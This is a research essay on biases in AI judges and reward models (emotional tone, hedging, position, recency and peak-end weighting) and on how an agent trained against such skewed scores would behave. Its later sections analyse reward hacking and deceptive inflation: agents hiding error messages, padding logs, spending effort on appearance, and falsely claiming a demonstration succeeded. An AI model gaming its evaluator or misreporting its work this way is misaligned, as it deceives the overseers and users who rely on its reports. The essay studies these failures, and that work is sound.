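Invented progress works because it is stated as fact, but judges that overweight salient moments may also be swayed by text that is merely striking. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* with pairs of answers, one of which was better. They used versions of these pairs in which a language model had rewritten one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The judges included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of a written verdict.

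An emotional tone counted against an answer. When the better answer had this tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. LLM judges from 2026 were also biased by tone. Rewriting the answers to sound emotional may also have made them less clear, so part of the penalty may be deserved. Even so, a striking passage can lower a score as well as raise it. Judges' preferences have also changed over time. The 2026 models marked down padded answers, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded them.

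Reward models can favor a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated without hedging. On average, five reward models chose the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often when it was hedged. On school mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest models, chose the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time.

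This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged answers, found the direction in which the activity differed, and removed it before the model calculated its score. The penalty for hedging then fell below two points in all five models. The tests used short answers to questions with known solutions, so the same correction might not work on a long report about a coding job.

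### What "recency bias" means

The term "recency bias" can be misleading here, because *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a preference for answers with a recent date, not for the final moments of a task. The researchers labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. For creative writing, the swap changed how often a judge chose the first answer by between 9 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 71 points (Claude 3 Haiku), in favour of the answer labelled 2025. The judges almost never mentioned the date when they explained these choices.

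A judge could have this preference and still weight every step of a trajectory equally, because the date on a label is unrelated to a step's position in the sequence.

### Position in a list of answers

Most research on position in automated judging concerns the order of competing answers. Lukassen and colleagues swapped two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the same prompt. The increase was 37 and 21 per 100 verdicts for two older judges, and at most 6 for each of five LLM judges from 2026. The typed decision models were more sensitive to order, with increases of up to 24.

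Reward models differ in which position they favor. Fein and colleagues gave five of them questions that listed four possible answers in a sentence, with the correct one either first or last. Four recent models were generally more accurate when it came first, while an older one, DeBERTa, was more accurate when it came last. On mathematics questions, the gap was 37 points for DeBERTa and between 4 and 24 points for the newer models. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it was only 2 or 3 points for the newer models.

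*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found that a small Qwen model used as a judge favoured the first answer in English and Hindi but the second in Arabic and Swahili. The differences were 4 to 9 points and came from only ten original answers per language, so they could easily be noise.

These results provide no evidence of a general preference for what comes last, and the newer reward models tend to favor earlier answers. But judging a list of answers is only weakly comparable to judging a trajectory. With a list, the judge must pick one of several competing answers, while the steps of a trajectory belong to the same piece of work and later steps build on earlier ones.

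### Position in a conversation

A closer comparison is a judge that reads a long conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested one version of this, in which a model grades many items in the same conversation and can see its earlier verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The history changed a model's usual answer in 15.3% of the comparisons. The average shift was about five percentage points, and 50 earlier verdicts had no more effect than five.

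The direction of this shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a move towards "no", but by the paper's own formula, the scores for all three kinds of history mean that "yes" became more common. Separate measurements of word probabilities in two models also showed that "yes" became more likely.

Temkit then placed five turns with "no" verdicts at the start, at the end or spread throughout a 50-turn conversation, with the other 45 turns evenly mixed. Two small models judged code after each version. The bias scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. These differences were not statistically significant, and Temkit concludes that position does not matter.

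The experiment can't really support that conclusion. With the same models and pieces of code, 50 evenly mixed turns produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45, which average about −0.38. The five extra "no" verdicts may have had no effect. If so, moving them could not show whether position matters.

Brown and colleagues also varied where they put their false note. It had the most effect in the judge's opening instructions or in a final message from the user, and roughly half as much in the middle of the trajectory. This difference may be due to who was speaking rather than to extra weight on both ends, because the note in the middle appeared as a line from the agent, while the other two came from people the judge is supposed to obey.

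Automated judges may also neglect the middle of a run for an independent reason. Temkit cites work by Liu and colleagues, which found that language models use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. If that holds for judges reading trajectories, an error halfway through a long run would be the easiest to miss, and an early error might be as visible as a late one.

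### Moving the same error

The earlier test for overweighted last replies in a chat would also work for automated judges. Researchers would damage one step at a time and compare how far the score falls. If the same damage lowers the score three times as much at the end as at the beginning, the judge gives the last step three times the weight of the first.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) started from 100 harmless artificial spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. In each new version, they replaced a single turn with an unsafe one, such as a threat or a scam. They did this for every turn, with eight kinds of unsafe content at five levels of severity, which gave 24,000 dialogues. Judges then scored each dialogue for safety from 0 to 1.

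The researchers measured how far an unsafe turn lowered the score, at the severity level with the smallest average effect. They then compared an unsafe last turn with an unsafe first turn. For a small Llama model reading transcripts, the score fell by 0.457 overall, and the gap between last and first averaged 0.310, about two-thirds of the overall drop.

Position affected other judges much less. A Qwen model reading transcripts had an overall drop of 0.229 and a gap of only 0.029. When it was also given the audio, the gap grew to 0.294. Position can therefore have almost no effect or a strong effect on the same judge, depending on whether it receives the transcript alone or the audio as well.

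These averages ignore the sign of the gap, so they show that position mattered but not whether the first or last turn counted for more. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that extra weight on recent turns could be one cause. The two placements also differ in what follows the unsafe turn. When it comes first, the rest of the conversation continues as if nobody had said anything wrong, which may make the remark seem less serious. When it comes last, there are no later turns to have that effect.

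KC has built some of the necessary tools for agents. *BabelJudge* includes nine ways to damage a good trajectory, such as giving a tool the wrong input, removing an intermediate step or altering a result. But KC gives no results for them, and the method does not compare the same damage at different positions.

An early mistake can do more damage than the same mistake near the end, because later steps may depend on it, so a judge would be right to penalize it more. To compare positions fairly, a researcher could use a task whose parts are independent and equally important, such as checking twenty unrelated contracts. The researcher could make the agent misread one contract, place that contract third, tenth or last, and keep the closing report the same. The work would be equally good each time, so any consistent difference in the score would come from the judge's own weights.

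## How does a skewed judgment become a training reward?

When a judge scores each trajectory, developers can use the score directly as the reward, so the agent trains on any skew in it. Developers more often ask human raters which of two trajectories is better, because people find comparing easier than scoring. A reward model is then needed to turn these choices into numerical rewards. Whether it preserves the weight raters give to different moments depends on what information it receives and how it combines the steps.

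### From a choice to a number

Once a rater has picked between trajectories A and B, or between short clips of them, developers need a rule that connects hidden scores to visible choices, and most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two trajectories have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that the rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

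The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Next, a training procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores make the rater's choices as probable as possible. If the rater picked A, it raises A's score relative to B's, and the change is largest where the model had scored B much higher. The finished model's scores then serve as the reward.

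An agent acts one step at a time, so it helps to have a reward for each step. The usual way to get one is to assume that a trajectory's score is the plain sum of its step rewards:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, point out that this assumes the rater assesses every step independently and then adds up the results accurately, without weights. They adopt the assumption for its "simplicity and mathematical convenience", but warn that it may seriously misdescribe how people judge.

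### A rater who cares more about the end

In the password-reset example, suppose that one mark in the overall score equals one point in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater who weights all steps equally scores the patchy run at 5.0 and the steady run at 6.0, and so picks the patchy run 27% of the time. A rater with the recency weights scores them at 6.5 and 6.0, and picks the patchy run 62% of the time. A peak-end rater scores them at 8.5 and 6.0, and picks the patchy run 92% of the time. Nothing in the data marks the recency and peak-end raters' choices as skewed, so the training procedure treats them as evidence of quality and fits rewards that put the patchy run ahead.

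Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built this kind of rater into a set of tests for reward-learning methods. Their simulated "myopic" rater watches a clip of $H$ steps and scores it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

In a 50-step clip, the last step counts about 175 times as much as the first, and the last ten steps have 65% of the weight. The reward models in the tests were still trained as if the rater weighted every step equally. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, uses the same rater as one of its simulated teachers.

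Lee and colleagues found that agents often did poorly when the simulated rater chose noisily or made random mistakes. They do not list short-sightedness among the damaging faults, but their tests would probably understate its harm to an agent that writes reports. A walking robot tends to move about equally well throughout a short clip, and giving some moments more weight does not change the rating of an even performance. The clips also came from all parts of the task, so a moment at the end of one clip could be at the start of another, and some of the extra weight on endings would cancel out. When a person reviews an agent's complete run, the closing report always comes at the end, so the extra weight on it would not cancel out in this way.

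### When the reward model receives one step at a time

Many reward models in robotics receive only the current situation and action, not the time or any earlier steps. Such a model can still learn to give late steps more weight if they look different from the others.

In the password-reset job, the closing report looks nothing like a test run or a page of code, so the reward model can learn to give 0.6 points for each mark of quality in a report and 0.1 points for each mark in any other step. The patchy run then totals 6.5 and the steady run 6.0, the same scores the recency-weighted rater gave. The model still uses a plain sum, but the points it gives each kind of step now include the rater's temporal weights.

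This doesn't work if the steps look alike. Suppose an agent reads three similar contracts, and the rater gives them weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Run A gets the first two right and the last one wrong, for a score of 0.2. Run B gets only the last one right, for a score of 0.8, so the rater tends to prefer it. A reward model that gives $a$ for a correct reading and $b$ for a wrong one gives A a total of $2a + b$ and B a total of $a + 2b$. It can prefer B only if $b$ is greater than $a$, which would mean rewarding mistakes more than correct readings. But whenever two runs differ on a single contract, the run that reads it correctly gets the higher score from the rater, and matching that preference requires $a$ to be greater than $b$.

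Because of its limited view, the model can only compromise. If errors are equally common in all three positions, the gap between $a$ and $b$ settles at roughly the average of the rater's weights, or one-third. The rater's late weighting then looks like noise. This accidentally removes the bias, so the agent has no reason to take more care over the last contract than the first.

Developers of language-model agents can't count on this accident, because these agents usually read a record of the work so far at each step, and even a label such as "contract 3 of 3" is enough to reveal their position in the task.

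### When the reward model reads the whole run

A reward model that scores the whole transcript with one number doesn't need such clues. Given enough comparisons, it could learn to score the patchy run at 6.5 and the steady run at 6.0 for a recency-weighted rater, or at 8.5 and 6.0 for a peak-end rater. A sum of separate step rewards can't reproduce the peak-end scores in general, because finding the peak means comparing steps with one another.

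*Preference Transformer* makes the unequal weights explicit. For each step, the model produces a reward based on everything up to that point and a weight based on the whole clip. The weighted sum then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the weights rose sharply at critical events, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

The researchers used the same human preferences to train agents with this model and with two others that assumed equal weights. The table compares the average scores with the result of training on the task's true reward. The first two rows show scores relative to an expert, and the last shows the success rate in per cent.

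| Task | True reward | Single steps, equal weights | History, equal weights | *Preference Transformer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The model with history and equal weights also used a different kind of neural network, so the weights alone don't explain the gap between the last two columns. *Preference Transformer* also did well with simulated raters that compared plain sums. The human raters were the researchers themselves.

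The method trains an agent on the step rewards alone, without the weights, which could remove a rater's bias. Suppose the model has learned the recency weights and the true marks. It predicts that the rater will favour the patchy run, 6.5 to 6.0, but the agent's rewards add up to 25 for the patchy run and 30 for the steady one, so the agent would learn to work steadily.

But the rater's choices alone can't guarantee this outcome, because they depend only on the product of each step's weight and reward. A second model could give every step a weight of 0.2 and put the rater's emphasis into the rewards, with 1, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 24 for the patchy run, and 3, 3, 3, 3 and 18 for the steady run. Its weighted sums are also 6.5 and 6.0, so it predicts the same choice. The rewards it passes on, which add up to 32.5 and 30, would train the agent to favour the report.

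### Good reasons to care about the end state

Some of the apparent overweighting of endings may be sensible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is certain to hit the wall, but the clip stops just before the impact. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The plain sum of rewards favours the first clip because nothing bad has happened in it yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

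Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that an agent could still collect from situation $s$. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 100 and a scrape a penalty of 5. The first car starts safely, with a value of 0, collects no penalty and ends in a situation worth −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts where a scrape is the best available result, with a value of −5. It takes the 5-point penalty and ends safely, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The calculation includes the end state because it predicts what comes next, and the start state because it sets how much the driver could have achieved.

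To see which rule people follow, the researchers taught online participants a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays for every move. They then collected 1,812 preferences between pairs of clips from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better than the sum of rewards did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). The improvement is modest, since regret gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the sum of rewards and 50% for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

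Rewards learned with the regret rule also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from. With many preferences, both rules led to near-optimal driving.

This defence of giving endings extra weight applies mainly to clips from the middle of a task. If two runs start in the same situation and both continue until the task is over, the rater has nothing left to predict, and the regret rule gives the same answer as the plain sum. A finished coding job is somewhere in between. The agent has stopped, but the developer still has to use and maintain the code, so a rater who gives extra weight to its condition is responding to the problems it will cause later.

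Knox and colleagues also identify a problem with length. Raters usually compare clips of equal length, so adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes both sums equally and leaves every predicted choice unchanged. But it can completely change what the agent should do. The van should hurry to its destination if it loses 1 point per move, but drive around forever if it gains 1 point per move. Under the plain-sum rule, an agent therefore can't learn from equal-length comparisons how heavily a longer job should be penalized, even if the raters don't neglect duration.

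### Changing the rater instead of the model

If raters don't follow the rule that a reward model assumes, developers can also try to change how the raters judge. In an early attempt, Bewley and Lecue showed people the two videos side by side in an endless loop with no time limit, hoping to reduce the peak-end effect somewhat. Looping makes the last moment stand out less, because the first moment immediately follows it, but it doesn't make a vivid moment any less vivid.

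Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three other methods with the delivery game. In the first, they showed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. In the second, they trained people to work out one of these quantities. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to compare summed rewards, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

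| Method | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | clear | clear |
| Training | 10 | clear | clear |
| Training in one game, judging another | 10 | clear | none |
| Changing the question | 9 | small | not significant |

Displaying the figure works only if developers already know the true reward, and then they don't need a rater. Training raters is more practical, but the training did not carry over to a new game, which the researchers suspect is because computing regret seems to be tiring. Participants in that experiment who received no special training also already judged close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

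More consistent judgments usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained to compare sums in the original game did so more faithfully, but the rewards learned from their choices were comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to the plain-sum rule's inability to identify the right reward, a weakness Knox and colleagues had described.

In a version of the game where some moves had random results, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to both where the van ended up and what it earned. The question shifted people significantly towards the regret rule, which the researchers had not intended. Wording can therefore affect how much a rater considers the end state, but its effects are small and hard to predict. The study did not test whether a question can make people weight the steps of a long job more evenly.

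### Learning from the moment someone steps in

A person supervising a robot can also interrupt and correct it, and the timing of the correction is informative. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections by 120 people watching a robot arm pick up and place objects. They used two methods to turn the period before each correction into comparisons between neighbouring moments.

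The simpler way assumes that the person's opinion of the robot falls steadily until they step in, so every moment is better than the next. The other, which the peak-end rule inspired, assumes that the person's opinion rises to a peak and then drops:

$$V_{t+1} > V_t \ \text{ before the peak}, \qquad V_t > V_{t+1} \ \text{ from the peak to the correction}$$

Nobody observes the peak, so the method alternates between estimating where it was and learning the values that follow from that estimate.

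The simpler assumption, a steady fall, did better than the peak and drop in both of Wang and Fitzgerald's tests. When they used the learned values to infer where the person wanted the object to go, the average error score was 0.159 for the steady fall and 0.239 for the peak and drop. When they predicted how soon the person would step in, the average errors were 0.94 and 1.11 seconds, respectively. They did not use the learned values to train a robot.

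The result gives no reason to include a peak effect in this kind of reward model. But it is little evidence about the peak-end rule, because these people were deciding from moment to moment whether to act, not judging an experience afterward.

### A bias towards peaks inside the learner

Even with accurate rewards, the agent's own learning procedure might overvalue a peak. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a simple simulated task with two doors, each leading to a path of ten steps. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and 0 at every other step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, which makes the steady path worth 16.05 and the peak path 12.81.

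A small neural network had to estimate these values from experience. After each step, it compared the value it had predicted with the reward it received plus its prediction for the next step, and used the error to adjust its estimates. The trace depth, $\lambda$, is a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how far credit for a reward reaches back to earlier steps. At trace depths between 0.15 and 0.50, the network valued the peak path more highly than the steady one.

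Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the size of the adjustments. The reward of 10 causes a large error, which leads the basic training method to make a large change in connections that the network also uses for other estimates. The wrong preference disappeared when they switched to RMSprop, a training method that scales down adjustments where recent ones have been large.

The timing of the peak may also be responsible. The researchers minimised a loss that multiplies the squared error at each step by $\lambda^t$, counting from $t = 0$. At a trace depth of 0.3, the error at the tenth step counts about one fifty-thousandth as much as the error at the first, so the network may learn little about the later steps. Over the first three steps, the peak path is better, at 9.0 against 5.7, and the steady path doesn't overtake it until the fifth. The network might therefore favour the peak path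 because its big reward comes early. Moving the reward of 10 to the eighth step would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment used one network with 16 hidden units and one artificial task, and it measured the network's estimates without letting an agent act on them. Developers usually train large language models with methods that, like RMSprop, adapt the size of each adjustment. The experiment is therefore a reason to check larger systems for this bias, but not evidence that they have it.

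### Is a reward at the last token a reward for the last token?

Developers often train a language model by giving it a single reward when it produces the last token of its answer. When a reward arrives doesn't determine which work it measures, so this practice is not in itself an extreme case of recency weighting.

If a judge reads the whole password-reset job, weights every step equally and gives the agent one reward at the end, the patchy run gets 5.0 and the steady run gets 6.0, so training favours steady work. If a judge with recency weights gives a reward after each step instead, the patchy run's rewards still add up to 6.5 and the steady run's to 6.0, so training favours patchy work. The skew comes from the judge's weights, not from the timing of the rewards.

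Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of human preferences to train language models treat a whole answer as a single step. The software records the score at the last token, but that score is for the complete text. With only one step, there are no separate rewards to weight, so any overweighting of the ending has to come from the person or model that read the answer.

A single late reward gives the agent little information about which steps earned it. The simplest form of training makes every action in an above-average run more likely, including the bad ones. If a recency-weighted judge prefers the patchy run, the agent learns to write that kind of report, but also to skim the code and skip tests, because those actions were part of the same run. Training needs many runs to separate the steps that raised the score from those that didn't.

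Discounting can further weaken the training signal for early steps, even when the judge gave them their full share of the score. If rewards lose 1% of their value per step, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for only 37% as much.

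## What would an agent optimised against such a score do?

If a skewed score is the reward and training works perfectly, the agent ends up doing whatever scores highest. Economists call this the agent's best response. For a simple model of a task, a few lines of algebra can show what the best response is and how much it reduces real quality.

### Eighteen units of effort

An agent has a task with ten steps and 18 units of effort, such as minutes of computing time, to divide among them. The quality of a step is the square root of the effort it receives, $q_t = \sqrt{e_t}$, so four times the effort gives twice the quality. All ten steps matter equally to the user, so the true value of the run is the sum of the ten qualities. The judge, however, gives the last step a weight of 3 and every other step a weight of 1. (Dividing these weights by 12 would make them add up to 1, as in the earlier examples,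 without changing the agent's best response.) The agent's problem is

$$\max \; \sum_{t=1}^{9} \sqrt{e_t} + 3\sqrt{e_{10}} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{10} e_t = 18$$

Extra effort at step $t$ raises the score at a rate of $w_t / (2\sqrt{e_t})$. If this rate were higher at one step than at another, the agent could gain by moving effort to the step with the higher rate, so at the best response the rate is the same at every step. Effort is therefore proportional to the weight squared. The squared weights are 1 for each of the first nine steps and 9 for the last. They add up to 18, which is the total effort, so the agent puts 1 unit into each of the first nine steps and 9 into the last.

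If the agent spread its effort evenly, the total quality would be 13.42 and the judged score 16.10. Maximising the judged score raises it to 18.00 but lowers the total quality to 12.00. The agent then puts half its effort into the last step, which deserves only a tenth, but the user loses just 11% of the quality because the extra effort does improve that step.

The damage grows if the agent can also spend effort on making the last step look good. Suppose appearance follows the same square-root rule and the judge counts it exactly like quality, although it is worth nothing to the user. The agent then spends 0.67 units on each of the first nine steps, 6 on the real last step and 6 on its appearance. The judged score rises to 22.05 while the true total falls to 9.80. Even the quality of the last step, which the judge weights most, falls from 3.00 to 2.45, because the agent diverts effort from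 real work to appearance.

### When only the peak and the end count

A judge who averages the best step and the last step produces a much more extreme result. The agent puts all 18 units into the last step, which reaches a quality of 4.24 and counts as both the best and the last. The other nine steps get nothing, so the true total is also 4.24. Splitting the units evenly between the last step and a separate peak would score only 3.00.

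| Case | Effort on each of the first nine steps | Real effort on the last step | Effort on appearance | True total | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even effort, last step weighted 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 13.42 | 16.10 |
| Best response, last step weighted 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 12.00 | 18.00 |
| The same, with appearance possible | 0.67 | 6 | 6 | 9.80 | 22.05 |
| Best response to the peak-end score | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

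The peak-end score is on a different scale from the others, so only the true totals are comparable across all four rows.

With tilted weights, every step still adds to the score, and the first bit of effort on a neglected step is very productive, so the tilt must be enormous to do as much harm as the peak-end score. Weighting the last step 10 times as heavily as the others lowers the true total to 7.72, and 30 times as heavily lowers it to 5.49. When a score takes a maximum, improving an ordinary step adds nothing unless that step overtakes the current peak, so the agent does best to pick one step and abandon the rest.

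Few real judges are likely to be this extreme, given the evidence that people also respond to the average. But optimising against a mixed score still lowers the true total. If half the score is the plain average of the ten steps and half is the peak-end score, the agent puts 16.75 units into the last step, and the true total is 7.44, which is 45% below what spreading effort evenly would achieve.

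### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment. Schools can measure how well pupils do on tests of basic skills, but not how curious they become. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but courtesy and attention to detail are harder to measure. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total. The worker therefore moves attention to whichever task pays more for a little extra. If the unmeasured task pays nothing, any bonus for the measured one leads the worker to stop giving the unmeasured one any attention.

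They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best linear pay scheme has no bonus, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. A fixed wage works in their model because people do some work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide that work between tasks. The closest equivalent in an AI agent would be good working habits it had before training on the score began.

The result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, a bonus for the first can increase both, and the optimal bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is then larger.

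Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training, using a model much like the ten-step one. They allow for an agent that partly pursues the user's real goal. If $r_i$ is the judge's weight on some aspect of quality and $v_i$ is its true weight, the agent behaves as if the weight were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, v_i$$

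where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives its behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the last of the ten steps has an effective weight of 2 instead of 3, and the true total falls only to 12.94.

Wang and Huang prove that whenever an evaluation leaves out some aspects of quality and $\lambda$ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into those aspects. The proof is sound for their model, but they go too far when they argue that a judge who gives one overall score can control only one aspect of quality. What the agent works on depends on the weights inside the score. An equally weighted sum of all ten steps is also a single number, and an agent that maximises it works exactly as the user would want.

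They also state that an aspect gets too much effort whenever the judge's weight on it exceeds its true weight. This is not always true in the ten-step model. Suppose the judge's weights are 40% for the last step, 12% for the ninth and 6% for each of the others. The ninth step's weight is above its true 10%, but an agent that follows the score alone gives it 1.28 units of effort instead of 1.8, because so much effort goes to the last step. A developer looking for neglected steps should therefore compare all the weights at once.

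### Good times before an election

Governments also face evaluators with short memories. *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus, 1989) restates a theory, first published by Nordhaus in 1975, of how elections cause swings in the economy. In this theory, voters judge a government by the economy's past performance, and the government wants only to be re-elected. It therefore fights inflation early in its term, which raises unemployment, and stimulates the economy as the election approaches. Much of the resulting inflation arrives after the vote.

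Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, reduces the theory to two periods, with an election at the end of the second. Voters divide their satisfaction with the first period by $1 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is their "forgetting rate". A rate of 2 gives the election period three times the weight of the first, as in the ten-step model. People expect inflation to stay the same as in the previous period, and output rises only when inflation is higher than they expect. Low inflation in the first period therefore means that less inflation is needed to produce a boom in the second.

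Solving Dubois's equations shows that inflation falls and then rises when

$$1 < \frac{2\, l\, \alpha\, \gamma}{m} < 2 + \rho$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far voters want output to exceed its normal level, $\gamma$ is how strongly surprise inflation raises output, and $l$ and $m$ are how much voters dislike low output and inflation. Forgetting widens the range in which a cycle occurs, but in this model a cycle can still occur when voters remember everything ($\rho = 0$), because the government ignores what happens after the election. An agent could likewise leave problems for the next session if the judge weights every step of the current one equally but ignores what comes afterwards.

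Governments that boost the economy before an election do so at the expense of the period after it. Dubois reports that early tests for this in unemployment and inflation gave mixed results. Tests on things that governments control directly, such as taxes and spending, have been much more convincing. If agents are similar, researchers should expect to see manipulation first in what an agent controls most easily, such as the wording of its report, and later in whether the software works.

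### Raters who see only part of the work

In the basic ten-step model, the judge sees the quality of every step correctly but weights the steps wrongly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. The rater reads some evidence, such as a log file, infers what the agent probably did in each run, and prefers the run that seems better. If developers train on these choices as though the rater had seen everything, they reward the agent for how good its runs look.

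Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the agent with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the agent's runs by more, and the agent looks better overall, for example because it hides failures. In overjustification, raters underestimate the agent's runs by less, but the true value of the work is lower, typically because the agent has given up some of that value to display what it did. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would inform the adviser better but leave no time to plan.

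A short argument shows that these are the only two possibilities. Let $J_{\text{obs}}$ be how good a policy's runs look on average and $J$ their true average value. Let $\bar{E}^{+}$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the runs and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

If training picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, its apparent performance minus its true performance must be higher than the best policy's. This means raters overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence.

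In one of their examples, an agent must install graphics software and can hide any error messages. If the log is silent, the rater must guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. When the rater rarely suspects hiding, the agent scores best by hiding errors. Suspicion removes that incentive but can create another. In a second example, installing NumPy, a Python library, leaves no message if it succeeds. If the rater takes silence to mean the agent skipped the job, the agent scores better by producing a long log that the rater would rather not read.

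Lang and colleagues calculated the levels of suspicion at which the best-scoring behaviour should change. In simulation, their trained agents switched at the predicted levels in the first example, and did so with four exceptions in the second. With a very suspicious rater, one agent attempted an installation it should have skipped, because the rater would have taken a silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. When the researchers built the rater's beliefs into the learning method, it found the best policy in three of four cases where the standard method had failed. This required exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs, which developers seldom have.

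In the ten-step model, the 6 units spent on appearance clearly count as deceptive inflation. The simpler shift of effort can fit the same formula. If the weights are rescaled to add up to ten, the judge scores the even run at its true value of 13.42 but scores the best response at 15.00, which is 3.00 above its true value. Calling this "deceptive" would be misleading, because the agent has hidden nothing and every visible improvement is real.

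### When the agent can't aim or can't shift

These results depend on the agent being able to tell which moment carries extra weight. It doesn't need to understand why, as long as that moment looks different from the others during training. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without doing what it was meant to reward. A survey of it, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), argues that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model a stronger ability, which is to represent the evaluator as something separate from the task, and that this can carry over to other tasks.

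If the triple weight is equally likely to fall on any of the ten steps and the agent can't tell which, each step has an expected weight of 1.2 and the agent does best by spreading its effort evenly. Dubois mentions an old proposal to choose election dates at random for the same reason. Uncertainty gives less protection when the judge rewards the peak wherever it occurs, because the agent can create a peak at a step of its choice.

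Some governments can choose the election date. Dubois describes the theory that they "surf" on the economic cycle, which means they wait for a boom instead of creating one, and then call the vote. An agent that decides when a job is finished could similarly stop after a successful test and before a harder one.

The agent must also be able to move effort or results between steps. Suppose that the last step can be no better than the weakest earlier step, as when a demonstration fails if any part of the program is broken. An agent facing the triple weight then does best by working evenly, because neglecting any step also weakens the last one. The peak-end score is still harmful, because the agent would spend 16.2 of its 18 units on one early showpiece, and the true total would be 8.05. Dependence between steps also limits only real quality, so an agent can still claim that a demonstration succeeded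 when the program does not work.

### A judge who expects the show

So far, the judge has taken the agent's performance at face value. Nordhaus's "ultrarational" voters look ahead and have the same information as the government. They would see through a boom before an election, so a government that knew this would not create one. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for a rater who knows the agent's exact policy and updates beliefs correctly, though they call these assumptions unrealistic. Such a rater is right on average about every policy, so the policy that looks best is the best.

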